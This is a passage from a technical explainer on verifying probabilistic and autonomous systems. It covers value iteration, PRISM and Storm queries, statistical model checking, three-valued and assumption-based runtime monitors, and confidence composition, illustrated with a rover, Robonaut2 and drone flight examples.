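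Value iteration approaches the correct answer but generally never reaches it, so the program needs a rule for stopping. For years, tools stopped when no value had changed by more than some small amount. But small changes can continue for a very long time and add up. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* with a model in which almost every step towards the target has an even chance of sending the system back to the start. With chains of 20 states, two model checkers using the old rule returned 0.247 for the minimum probability and 0.500 for the maximum. The correct values are 1/3 and 2/3.

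One remedy is to calculate a second set of values that starts too high and comes down. The true probability always lies between the two, and the program stops when they are close enough. For the rover, the upper values start at 1 everywhere except "stuck", and after 15 rounds the bounds at waypoint 0 are 0.8021 and 0.8027. In an MDP, the program must first merge groups of states in which a policy could stay forever, because the upper values there could otherwise remain at 1.

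The equations can also be written as a linear program that minimises the sum of all x(s), subject to x(s) being at least the weighted average for every action. In theory, linear programming scales better, because its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, while value iteration can need exponentially many rounds. In practice, value iteration often beats general-purpose linear-programming solvers on common benchmarks, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Linear programming also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Hartmanns and colleagues found that all nine solvers they tested using ordinary rounded arithmetic failed on their model once the chains were long enough. Exact arithmetic gave correct results but took longer.

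### Putting the question to PRISM or Storm

PRISM and the newer model checker Storm automate this process. The user describes the model in a short program, and the tool builds the reachable states and solves the equations. Both tools can calculate probabilities and expected totals, such as energy used, and can output a policy that achieves the best value.

The requirement "the probability of failure is at most 5%" becomes P<=0.05 [ F "stuck" ], where F means "eventually". If "=?" replaces the bound, the model checker computes the probability itself. The letter R denotes an expected total, here the number of attempts before the rover either arrives or gets stuck. Both outcomes have the label "finished".

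| Query | Answer for normal driving |
|---|---|
| P=? [ F "goal" ] | 0.803 |
| P=? [ F<=12 "goal" ] | 0.750 |
| P<=0.05 [ F "stuck" ] | False (the probability is 0.197) |
| R{"attempts"}=? [ F "finished" ] | 9.87 |

The rover currently gets stuck on one attempt in 50. To meet the 5% requirement over ten legs, that rate would have to fall to about one in 210 or lower, if the chance of no progress stayed at 0.08.

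On an MDP, a bound must hold for every policy, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains. This is the right test when the environment makes the choices. If the system makes them, its designers may need only one good policy, which they can find by computing Pmin=? [ F "stuck" ]. For the rover that can drive carefully, the minimum probability is 0.095, so no policy meets the 5% requirement.

The tools also accept full LTL formulas. As in ordinary model checking, they combine the model with an automaton, but here the automaton must be deterministic. The Büchi automaton that guessed which fault would go unreported would not work, because the correct guess would depend on random events that had not yet happened. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the complexity as polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

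*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the process on First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A die roll determines whether they pick a particular fruit, pick any fruit they choose or move the raven forward. The model has about 22,500 states, and the players win with probability 0.631 if they make the best choices.

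Such a policy requires knowing the exact state, but robots often don't know it. Volk and colleagues also consider a version in which someone secretly removes fruit before the game starts. The players would win with probability 0.666 if they could see the trees, but only 0.660 if they had to infer what was left. The difference is tiny in this game, but calculating the second probability took significantly longer. This kind of problem is called a partially observable MDP. No algorithm can solve every such problem, so Storm calculates upper and lower bounds instead.

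### How a small error grows

Suppose the engineers have misjudged the ground, and the true probabilities for normal driving are 0.87 for advancing, 0.08 for no progress and 0.05 for getting stuck. One leg then succeeds with probability 0.87/0.92, or 0.946, and all ten legs succeed with probability 0.57. The calculation is exact both times, but an error of three percentage points in the chance of getting stuck changes the result by 23 points.

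The error grows because the rover has to survive ten legs in a row. On a single leg, the same mistake would lower the chance of success by only about three points. The effect also depends on which probability is wrong. If the missing three points had gone to "no progress" instead, giving 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, the chance of arriving would have fallen only from 0.803 to 0.797, because a rover that makes no progress can try again. Engineers with limited time for trials should therefore spend it measuring how often the rover gets stuck.

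Rare events are the hardest to measure. In 50 attempts, a rover with a 5% chance of getting stuck each time will get stuck at most once about 28% of the time. Engineers who saw it get stuck once would estimate the chance at 2%, and any calculation based on that estimate would be too optimistic.

Other models show the same sensitivity. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the Orchard die vary by 1/36 either way, the players' best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. The players' choices during the game had a much smaller effect. Suilen, Parker and colleagues warn in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that small changes in the probabilities can also make a previously optimal policy perform badly. An interval model, which gives each probability as a range, at least shows how much the answer could vary.

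### Simulating instead of searching

Value iteration stores a value for every state, so state explosion limits it too. Statistical model checking avoids the problem by simulating the model many times and counting how often the requirement holds. Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method needs only a system that can be run, and that the runs are easy to divide among many computers.

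The result is an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. To get within ε of the model's true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to perform

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that means 18,445 runs, whether the model has twelve states or twelve billion, although each run may take longer on a larger model. A margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend a tighter calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

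They also found that many tools use formulas whose margins of error are wrong more often than stated. Of ten tools that let the user set the margin in advance, only two used a provably sound method by default. The textbook formula based on the bell curve is especially misleading for rare failures. If 50 simulated journeys all succeed, this formula gives a failure probability of zero with no margin of error, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from zero to about 7%.

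Checking a probability against a bound can take far fewer runs than estimating it. In a sequential test, engineers assess the evidence after each run and stop as soon as it is strong enough. To check the 5% requirement, they might compare a failure probability of 4% with one of 6%. Each failed journey multiplies the odds in favour of 6% by 1.5, and each successful one multiplies them by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98. If the test stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 either way, it will usually reject the rover, whose failure probability in the model is 19.7%, after about 75 journeys. The test would need many more journeys for a rover whose failure probability was close to 5%, and it does not guarantee a correct answer for one between 4% and 6%.

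Statistical model checking does not suit MDPs, because simulating one requires some way to make its choices. PRISM makes them at random and displays a warning. For the rover that can drive normally or carefully, random choices would give a probability of arrival of about 0.84, between the worst case of 0.80 and the best case of 0.91.

Simulation avoids the computation that exhaustive search requires, but its estimates still depend on the model. If engineers simulate normal driving with a 2% chance of getting stuck when the true figure is 5%, the estimate will settle near 0.80. More runs will only narrow the margin of error around this wrong number, because the margin accounts only for sampling error. Running the system's real software inside the simulator only partly solves this problem. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a method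 that needs no description of the inner workings of a ship's systems, but it still defines the probability of failure in terms of a model of the disturbances they face.

The dependence disappears only if the samples come from the real system in its real surroundings. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, proposed a test for deployed systems that engineers can observe but not control, and Younes (2005) developed another for a fixed set of recorded runs. Engineers then have to accept whatever precision the records allow. By the formula above, 100 recorded journeys give a margin of about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to one point could take 9,701 real journeys, about 1,900 of which would end with a stuck rover at the failure rate first assumed. The estimate would still apply only to ground similar to where the rover had driven.

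## How a runtime monitor judges a system while it runs

Statistical model checking needs many journeys and estimates how often they succeed. A runtime monitor judges a single journey, and it usually has to do so before the journey is over. This is awkward because an LTL formula is true or false of an endless sequence of states, while a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) deal with the problem by using three verdicts. Given a trace and a formula, the monitor answers:

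- "satisfied" if every endless continuation of the trace satisfies the formula;
- "violated" if no continuation does;
- "not yet known" in all other cases.

Suppose the requirement is "(not stuck) until goal" and the rover has reached waypoint 5. A monitor that can only output yes or no would have to report the journey as a success or a failure, and either verdict could turn out to be wrong.

Judging one trace takes far less computation than checking every behaviour of a model. It also requires no model, so engineers can monitor a system whose inner workings they don't know. But when a model checker finds a path that returns to an earlier state, this shows that the system could repeat the loop forever. A monitor can't establish this from a repeated reading, because the reading leaves out most of the system's real state. If the monitor reads "waypoint 0" twice in a row, the rover's wheels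 may have dug themselves deeper between readings, or they may be about to grip.

### From formula to monitor

The construction reuses the Büchi automata of LTL model checking.

1. Translate the formula into one automaton and its negation into another.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which some endless input could still lead to acceptance. These are the states that can reach an accepting state on a cycle. Delete all the others.
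3. Make both automata deterministic. Each new machine keeps track of all the states that the old automaton could be in after the observations so far.
4. Run the two machines side by side on the trace. If the machine for the negation has no possible state left, nothing can violate the formula any more, and the verdict is "satisfied". If the machine for the formula has none left, the verdict is "violated". As long as both have at least one, the verdict is "not yet known".
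5. Merge states of the combined machine that give the same verdicts on every continuation.

The automaton for "(not stuck) until goal" has two states, "en route" and "arrived", of which only "arrived" is accepting. It stays in "en route" while it reads ordinary waypoints, moves to "arrived" when it reads the goal, and remains there whatever follows. It has no transition for getting stuck en route.

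The automaton for the negation has the states "en route" and "failed". It moves to "failed" if the rover gets stuck and has no transition for reaching the goal. Both states are accepting, because a rover that travels forever without arriving also violates the requirement. Every state in the two automata can lead to acceptance, so step 2 deletes nothing. The monitor processes the trace 0, 1, 1, stuck as follows.

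| Observation | Formula's automaton | Negation's automaton | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | en route | en route | Not yet known |
| 1 | en route | en route | Not yet known |
| 1 | en route | en route | Not yet known |
| stuck | no state left | failed | Violated |

If the rover had reached waypoint 10 instead, the negation's automaton would have had no state left and the verdict would have been "satisfied". Getting stuck afterwards would not have changed that verdict. The finished monitor needs only three states, one for each verdict.

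Step 2 matters when an automaton contains dead ends. For example, a program that translates the formula into an automaton might add a state for failed journeys, where the automaton loops forever without accepting. If that state remained, the monitor would still output "not yet known" after the rover got stuck. Deleting such states ensures that the monitor gives its final verdict at the first observation that determines it.

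Steps 1 and 3 can each make the machine exponentially larger, so in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tested the construction on 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of real specifications. For the 54 formulas where a monitor could reach a definite verdict, the monitor always had fewer states than the two Büchi automata combined. A monitor needs to store only its current state, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the trace.

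### What a finite trace can settle

The other 43 formulas each produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "not yet known". Four requirements for the rover show how this can happen. In the last one, "contact" means radio contact with the rover's operators.

| Requirement | Can a trace confirm it? | Can a trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| always (not stuck) | No | Yes, if the rover gets stuck |
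| eventually goal | Yes, if the rover arrives | No |
| (not stuck) until goal | Yes, if it arrives without getting stuck first | Yes, if it gets stuck first |
| always (eventually contact) | No | No |

The rover may get stuck on its next attempt, however long it has avoided getting stuck so far. The last requirement is that contact keep recurring forever. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute this from what it has observed, because any contact may be the last and contact may resume after any period of silence.

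A formula is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to "satisfied" or "violated". The first three requirements in the table are monitorable and the fourth is not. Safety properties are always monitorable, and Bauer and colleagues show that, contrary to common belief, some other properties are too.

Monitorability means only that a verdict remains possible, so a monitor may never reach one even for a monitorable requirement. For example, a rover might be required either to drive forever or to reach its goal after doing nothing but driving and charging. This requirement is monitorable because reaching the goal in this way confirms it, and doing anything else first refutes it. But the monitor returns "not yet known" forever if the rover drives forever, which satisfies the requirement, or charges forever, which violates it.

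One remedy is to add provisional verdicts. Schirmer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), describes a scheme that splits "not yet known" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the requirement that the controller eventually receive a report of every fault, the verdict is "presumably false" while a report is outstanding and "presumably true" otherwise. An operator can act on this distinction even though either verdict may later change.

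Knowledge about the system can also help a monitor reach a verdict in more cases. A monitor cannot refute "eventually goal", partly because the formula allows a stuck rover to get free. *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, by Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues (2022), describes monitors that use such knowledge. If the engineers add the assumption that a stuck rover stays stuck, the monitor considers only continuations consistent with it and can report "violated" as soon as the rover gets stuck. The verdict then depends on the assumption, which is one reason to monitor assumptions too.

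A monitor is also limited when it sees only one execution, because some requirements depend on what the system could do in other runs. In *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2025) study how much more a monitor can establish from several runs of the same system. In one example, a server that can receive a query must not also be able to close the connection at that point. A monitor cannot detect a violation from a single run, but it can from two if one begins with a query and the other with a closure.

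Sometimes even two runs are not enough. Suppose a server that has received a query must never be in a state where it could either answer the query or allocate more memory. One run shows a query followed by an answer, and another shows a query followed by an allocation. These runs refute the requirement only if receiving a query always leads to the same state. Otherwise, the server may have answered from one state and allocated memory from another, without both actions being possible in either. Achilleos and colleagues identify which requirements become monitorable with repeated runs and show how to work out the number of runs a requirement needs from its formula. Their method assumes that every run starts from the same state, which is reasonable for a program that restarts cleanly but harder to justify for a rover, whose wheels wear a little more on each journey.

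### Adding a deadline

Most practical monitors avoid waiting forever because their requirements include a time limit, such as "reach the goal within forty attempts". A time limit helps even with the requirement that could not be monitored at all, because a monitor can detect a violation of "always (contact within 24 hours)" after any 24 hours without contact.

A deadline changes the requirement, so engineers need to choose it carefully. With the probabilities used earlier for normal driving and a twelve-attempt deadline, the monitor would report a violation in about 5% of all journeys, even though the rover would have succeeded a little later. A forty-attempt deadline would eliminate almost all of these reports, but if the rover got stuck on its third attempt, the monitor might not report a violation until 37 attempts later. The assumption that a stuck rover stays stuck would remove this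 delay.

Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) gives every temporal operator a bounded time interval. R2U2, a monitoring system for spacecraft, aircraft and robots, uses this logic. *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* (Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate, before the system runs, the longest possible wait for a verdict. A plain fact such as "the rover is at the goal" needs no wait. The wait for an "and" or "or" formula is the longer of the waits for its two parts. "Always" and "eventually" add the end of their time interval to the wait for the formula they apply to.

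For example, a requirement might be that every fault in the next 100 steps leads to a report within 5 steps. The inner time limit is 5 steps and the outer one is 100, so a verdict takes at most 105 steps. The monitor can detect a violation much sooner. If a fault occurs at step 10 and no report has arrived by step 15, the system has already violated the requirement.

### Measuring the margin

A monitor can return the same verdict, "not yet known", for a rover that passes an obstacle at 50 m and one that nearly hits it. Signal temporal logic (STL) distinguishes these cases by using numerical measurements to give each trace a margin, also called its robustness. The margin is positive if the trace satisfies the requirement and negative if the trace violates it. Its size shows how far the trace is from the boundary between the two.

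Suppose the rover must always stay more than 2 m from an obstacle, and it measures distances of 5, 3.4 and 2.6 m. Subtracting 2 m from each gives 3, 1.4 and 0.6 m. Because the rule must hold at every measurement, the margin is the smallest of these values, 0.6 m. If the next measurement is 1.7 m, the margin drops to −0.3 m and the rover has broken the rule.

Schirmer gives the general rules, in which ρ(φ, σ) is the margin of formula φ on trace σ and σ[i:] is the part of the trace from step i onwards:

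- for a numerical condition f ≥ 0, the margin is the value of f at the first step of the trace;
- ρ(not φ, σ) = −ρ(φ, σ);
- ρ(φ and ψ, σ) = min(ρ(φ, σ), ρ(ψ, σ)), and "or" takes the maximum;
- ρ(always φ, σ) = min over i of ρ(φ, σ[i:]), and "eventually" takes the maximum.

These rules also cover nested requirements. In one of Schirmer's examples, a drone preparing to land on a ship must at some point stay within 2 m of a position 20 m behind the ship for six consecutive readings. At each reading, f is 2 m minus the drone's distance from that position. The monitor finds the smallest f in every group of six consecutive readings, and the margin is the largest of these minimums.

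As new readings arrive, the margin of a simple "always" requirement can fall but not rise, and the reverse holds for a simple "eventually" requirement. This corresponds to a monitor being able to refute the first kind and confirm the second. The rover's 0.6 m is therefore its margin so far and does not predict the next reading.

The margin also helps engineers allow for measurement error. If the distance sensor is accurate to within 0.5 m, the rover was at least 2.1 m away at every reading, but if the error can be 0.7 m, the true distance might have been 1.9 m. These calculations cover only the moments of measurement, not the movement between them. When a requirement combines a distance in metres with a battery level in per cent, the minimum of the two means little unless engineers first put both on a sensible common scale.

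### Missing and unreliable observations

The examples so far assume that the monitor receives a complete and correct observation at every step. On a real machine, sensors report at different rates, messages go missing and some readings are wrong.

If an observation is missing, a monitor can check every value it might have had. Suppose the rover's trace is 0, 1, then a gap, then 2. The rover might have got stuck during the gap and then freed itself, so a monitor that uses only the formula can't rule out a violation of "(not stuck) until goal". If the monitor is also given the assumption that a stuck rover stays stuck, it can conclude that the rover wasn't stuck before it reached waypoint 2. Kallwies and colleagues combine uncertain inputs and assumptions in this way.

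Recurrent monitors address a drawback of three-valued monitors, whose final verdicts are permanent. If a robot must keep its distance from nearby objects, a three-valued monitor that reports "violated" after the first close approach can't report the second. A recurrent monitor evaluates the requirement afresh at each step, so it can raise an alarm while the robot is too close and withdraw it afterwards. For formulas that refer only to the past and present, it always gives a definite verdict and needs a fixed amount of memory, but no fixed amount is enough in general for formulas about an unlimited future.

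A wrong reading can cause a false alarm. Satellite navigation sometimes makes an aircraft appear to jump from one place to another, and a monitor that ended the flight after every jump would itself be a hazard. Schirmer recommends that monitors tolerate brief, harmless glitches. In one of his examples, the monitor warns of poor satellite coverage only if the average number of satellites in range over one second is below seven. However, averaging also delays the response to a real fault.

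The choice of calculation also affects how much memory a monitor needs. A monitor can update an average from running totals, but it generally has to store all the readings in the period to find an exact median. RTLola, the language Schirmer uses for most of his monitors, can calculate a memory limit in advance if the specification uses only suitable functions.

### A monitor in a robot's knee

Robonaut2, a humanoid robot that NASA sent to the International Space Station, shows how tight these limits can be. The position sensors in its knees sometimes returned faulty data, and its control system could not distinguish this from a strong force on the joint. For safety, the robot froze mid-task until ground controllers found the cause.

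The two kinds of fault follow different patterns over time, so a monitor could tell them apart. Because no new hardware would be launched for it, the monitor had to fit into the space left on a configurable chip next to the knee, without disturbing the joint controller already there. The most compact existing version of R2U2 was too large. Engineers also had to be able to change the monitor's requirements from the ground without rebuilding the circuit.

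Kempa and colleagues redesigned how R2U2 stores intermediate results. For example, in "the knee is loaded, and the sensor recovers within 5 steps", R2U2 can judge the first half immediately but may have to wait 5 steps to judge the second, so it needs room for up to six answers about the first half. Repeating this calculation for each part of a formula gives the total storage needed in advance, and parts that appear more than once can share storage. The new version fitted, and on Robonaut2 hardware that NASA had lent to the team, it distinguished the knee faults in real time and produced no false positives.

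*R2U2 Playground*, by Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025), lists other systems that have used R2U2, including two NASA drones, a sounding rocket, a small satellite and the software that manages NASA's planned Lunar Gateway station. It warns that the monitor's usefulness is "highly sensitive" to correct configuration, and that writing specifications that capture the real requirements remains difficult. The playground is a website where engineers can step through a trace and see how the monitor reaches each verdict.

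### Monitors in flight

Schirmer tested several monitors on aircraft. In one flight, a drone had to visit ten waypoints in order while staying within 10 m of its planned path. It had 30 seconds to come within 5 m of each new waypoint. The drone kept to the path throughout, so a check on the path alone would have found no problem, but the monitor detected that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last.

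Another monitor checked a neural network that detected people at a landing site, where the researchers had placed mannequins. The network analysed about three camera images per second, while a conventional program searched laser measurements for raised shapes about 20 times per second. Whenever the network reported a person, the monitor looked for a matching shape from the previous 200 milliseconds and rejected the report if there was none. In flight, it confirmed correct detections and rejected a false one. Missing a person is the more dangerous error for a landing aircraft, but the monitor can't catch it because it acts only when the network reports somebody.

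Monitors can have faults too. Schirmer examined ten specifications that were based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center and that their writers had tested and believed correct. He added assumptions about each monitor's inputs and assertions about its outputs, then used a solver to search for inputs that satisfied the assumptions but broke an assertion. Four of the ten specifications contained errors. One compared its warning levels with the amount of fuel used instead of the amount left. Another could report a frozen sensor at the start of a flight because the monitor filled in missing earlier readings with zeros.

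The proofs can also save time during operation. Once the solver has proved that the assertions follow from the assumptions, the monitor can check the assumptions first and the assertions only if an assumption fails. In Schirmer's measurements, this cut the time per event by up to 64% when all the assumptions held, but increased it by up to 34% when they all failed.

### Late warnings and the choice of remedy

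A correct monitor can still give its verdict too late. "Always (not stuck)" is violated only once the rover is stuck, and a margin of 0.6 m is too small for a rover that needs a metre to stop. Engineers therefore set the alarm to go off some distance before the danger, and they have to know how far the rover will travel while it responds.

In Schirmer's simulations of unmanned cargo aircraft, a monitor ended the flight when an aircraft crossed a virtual boundary. The aircraft was then supposed to land in a buffer zone beyond the boundary. Two fixed-wing designs descended by parachute and always landed within their 400 m buffer. A gyrocopter, which cuts its engine and spirals down on its freely turning rotor, had a 1,200 m buffer but sometimes drifted past it in a strong breeze of 12.4 m/s. The monitor had detected the crossing, but the engineers had underestimated the wind's effect on the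 descent. Schirmer proposes a larger buffer or a ban on flying in such wind. Some monitors try to gain time by predicting violations, which requires a model of how the system will move.

Designers must also specify how the system recovers after an alarm. ASTM F3269-21, an aviation standard that Schirmer follows, separates the monitor from the recovery functions it can hand control to. The right recovery depends on the situation. An aircraft might brake during take-off, open a parachute while cruising, or abort a landing and go around. Two alarms may also call for different actions. For example, one of the ten specifications was supposed to decide which of two sensors to trust. The solver found that if both scored exactly 50%, the monitor would report both as trustworthy, and the designers would have to decide which one took priority.

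## Checking the assumptions made about the environment

A monitor can check the environment as well as the system. This is most useful when a proof relies on an assumption about the environment, as it may for the cruise control agent. Its model checker, Agent Java PathFinder, can either try all 16 combinations of the agent's four yes/no inputs at every consultation or leave some out.

Ferrando and colleagues call an environment model unstructured if it allows all the combinations, in any order. A proof based on such a model needs no assumption about how drivers or traffic behave. A structured model leaves out combinations or sequences that the engineers do not expect.

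The unstructured model is safer, but it soon becomes too large to search, because each new input doubles the number of combinations. It is also pessimistic, since a requirement may fail only on a sequence of inputs that never occurs in practice. A structured model reduces both problems, but its assumptions may be false.

### One description for the proof and the monitor

To reduce this risk, Ferrando and colleagues have engineers write down their assumptions once, in a small language with three kinds of rule:

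- A "when" rule allows one belief only while another holds, or only while another does not.
- A "before" rule forbids a belief until another belief has appeared or the agent has performed a certain action.
- A "cause" rule requires an action to produce a certain belief.

A compiler translates the rules into a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. The events are the agent's actions and the changes in its beliefs. One program turns the trace expression into an environment model for the model checker, leaving out inputs that break the rules. Another program uses the same expression to monitor the running system and reports an error at the first event the expression does not allow.

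With two separate descriptions, engineers could change the assumptions behind the proof and forget to change the monitor. A single description prevents that mistake but does not guarantee that the two programs agree. Ferrando and colleagues leave to future work the proof that the generated environment model behaves as the trace expression specifies. ModelPlex, a method for checking physical motion, does include a proof linking its monitors to the verified model.

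### A driver who breaks the rule

The cruise control agent had two rules: the driver accelerates only when it is safe to do so, and the car does not reach the speed limit until the driver has accelerated at least once. These rules allow 6 of the 16 combinations until the driver first accelerates, and 12 afterwards. The requirement was that, once the car has believed that accelerating is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes this or is braking. The rules cut the check from 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds with the unstructured model to 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds with the structured one.

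For this agent the rules only saved time, because the unstructured check had already proved the requirement for all inputs. The second rule is also doubtful. The agent is meant to bring the car up to the speed limit, and it would break the rule if it did so before the driver had touched the accelerator.

The first rule became essential when Ferrando and colleagues changed the program. The original agent let the driver accelerate only when this was safe, and it braked in unsafe conditions even if the driver was pressing the accelerator. They thought an autonomous vehicle should not override its driver like this, so they removed both restrictions. The unstructured check then correctly failed, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can prevent the car from ever braking. The structured check succeeded because its first rule excludes such drivers. In a motorway simulator,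 however, a driver could still accelerate when it was unsafe and cause a crash. The monitor reported the broken rule as soon as the unsafe acceleration began.

To check this rule, the monitor needs only three states:

| Current state | Driver starts accelerating | Driver stops accelerating | Accelerating becomes safe | Accelerating becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not accelerating | Violation | No change | Go to "safe, not accelerating" | No change |
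| Safe, driver not accelerating | Go to "safe, accelerating" | No change | No change | Go to "unsafe, not accelerating" |
| Safe, driver accelerating | No change | Go to "safe, not accelerating" | No change | Violation |

The last row makes the assumption stronger than it sounds. If another car cuts in while the driver is accelerating, the situation becomes unsafe and the rule fails before the driver can react. A more realistic rule would give the driver a second or two to release the pedal. However, the language cannot express time limits, and the engineers would then have to prove that the car stays safe during those seconds.

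### A mast that fails to open

Ferrando and colleagues' second example was a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, which patrolled four waypoints on Mars. The agent could receive eight beliefs from its environment, which was assumed to follow nine rules. Three required the wheels, mast and arm to signal that they were ready before the rover could complete a movement. Two ruled out the mast or the arm being open and closed at once. Under the other four, every command to open or close the mast or the arm succeeded.

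The requirement was that whenever the rover patrols the first waypoint with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually patrol the second with its mast closed and its arm open. The model checker ran out of memory without the rules, but with them it proved the requirement in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states.

Engineers can trust some of the rules more than others. A mast cannot be both open and closed, so only a faulty sensor could break that rule. But the four rules about commands assume that the machinery never fails, and a motor on Mars may well do so. To test the monitor, the researchers made the mast fail to open. The monitor detected the problem when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. If the rover had waited for the mast before doing anything else, the monitor would have reported nothing, because the rule sets no deadline for the mast to open.

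The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover, on a laptop processor. Neither the time per event nor the memory use grew noticeably over traces of up to about 500 events. This overhead is small, although a real rover's computer would be slower. Both studies used simulators, and the researchers provoked the violations themselves. The results therefore show that the monitor can detect a broken rule, but not how often real conditions would break one.

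### Using a model to decide earlier

Assumptions can also help a monitor reach a verdict sooner, as the assumption that a stuck rover stays stuck did. In assumption-based runtime verification, the assumption can be a whole model of the system. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, define four verdicts. Let K be the model, u the observations so far, and L(K, u) the set of endless behaviours of K that are consistent with u. The verdict is:

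- "out of model" if L(K, u) is empty;
- "satisfied" if L(K, u) is not empty and every behaviour in it meets the requirement;
- "violated" if L(K, u) is not empty and no behaviour in it meets the requirement;
- "not yet known" otherwise.

Cimatti and colleagues call the second and third verdicts conditional, because they are correct only if the real system follows the model.

The example is a water heater. While it is heating, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 100. While it is off, the temperature falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 0. A fault switches the heater off permanently. The monitor can observe the temperature and the command to switch on, but not the fault or whether the heater is heating. The requirement is that whenever someone switches the heater on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees.

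Suppose someone switches the heater on at 0 degrees, and the next two readings are 20 and 10. An ordinary monitor would have to report "not yet known", since the water might still reach 100 degrees. In the model, a heater that has started heating stops only if it has a fault, and the fault is permanent. The assumption-based monitor can therefore report "violated" as soon as the temperature drops.

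The monitor can use the same reasoning to detect early that a deadline will be missed. If the water must reach 100 degrees within seven steps and is still below 40 after four, even the fastest heating can add only 60 degrees in the remaining three. The monitor can therefore report the violation three steps before the deadline.

The monitor tracks two sets of possible system states. The requirement could still turn out true from the states in the first set, and false from those in the second. At each observation, the monitor moves both sets forward one step through the model and removes any states that contradict the observation. It then checks whether an endless behaviour can still start from each set. As in an ordinary monitor, the verdict is "true" if one can start only from the first set, "false" if only from the second, and "not yet known" if from both. If none can start from either set,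 the observed trace does not fit the model. A monitor without a model never needs this fourth verdict, because at least one continuation is always possible.

The rover's slide from waypoint 5 back to waypoint 4 would trigger the extra verdict, because no behaviour of its model includes that move. For the heater, a jump from 20 to 60 degrees in one step would also trigger it.

However, a false model can produce a wrong verdict before any observation contradicts it. Suppose the temperature fell from 20 to 10 degrees because somebody added cold water. The model doesn't include added water, but it allows a fall of 10 degrees after a fault, so the monitor would wrongly report that the water will never reach 100. The verdict would change to "out of model" only when the temperature rose again. By then, an operator might have replaced a working heater because of a verdict that followed correctly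 from a false assumption.

The method also requires much more computation than an ordinary monitor. Since temperatures can take infinitely many values, the monitor represents its sets of states by formulas, which can grow without limit in the worst case. It may also have to run a model checker after an observation. Cimatti and colleagues first try checks that need less computation, so their monitor needs the full model checker at most twice per run.

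### From confidence in assumptions to confidence in the guarantee

An autonomous system often cannot be certain whether an assumption holds. A proof may assume, for example, that an underwater vehicle's sonar measures distances to within a metre, but the vehicle does not know the true distance. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose estimating the probability that each assumption holds and combining these estimates into a confidence in the whole guarantee. If the estimates are accurate, the result is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, because the system is safe whenever all the assumptions hold and may be safe even when some do not.

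The first step is to work out which assumptions matter at a given moment. In one example, a vehicle follows a pipeline on the seabed and avoids obstacles. Two of the six assumptions are that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle and that it never reports one that is not there. Only the first of these matters when the detector reports nothing, and only the second matters when it reports an obstacle. Requiring both at all times would make the confidence lower than necessary.

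Ruchkin and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this step correctly, but their formula swaps the two assumptions. A monitor built from that formula would ignore the risk of a missed obstacle whenever the detector reported none, which is when that risk matters.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) develops and tests a way to combine the confidences of monitors that each check an assumption. Each monitor must be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a confidence of 0.8, its assumption holds in about 80% of such cases. Engineers can adjust a poorly calibrated monitor using recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held.

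If a proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.72. This is correct if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. The range widens as engineers add assumptions. With six assumptions at 0.95 each, multiplication gives 0.74, but the probability that all six hold could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95.

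Multiplication gives the probability that the assumptions hold, which is not yet the probability that the system is safe. To connect the two, Ruchkin and colleagues need three conditions:

- If the real system behaves in a way that the model does not allow, the probability that it is nevertheless safe is at most e₁.
- If the model's behaviour breaks the assumptions, the probability that it is nevertheless safe is at most e₂.
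- The combined confidence differs from the true probability that the assumptions hold by at most e₃ on average.

The combined confidence then differs from the true probability of safety by at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃ on average. The first two conditions exclude models and assumptions that are much too narrow, because if a system often remains safe outside them, low confidence in the assumptions does not reliably indicate danger. Engineers who want only to avoid overestimating safety can drop these two conditions, but they still need a valid proof and a combined confidence that does not overestimate the assumptions.

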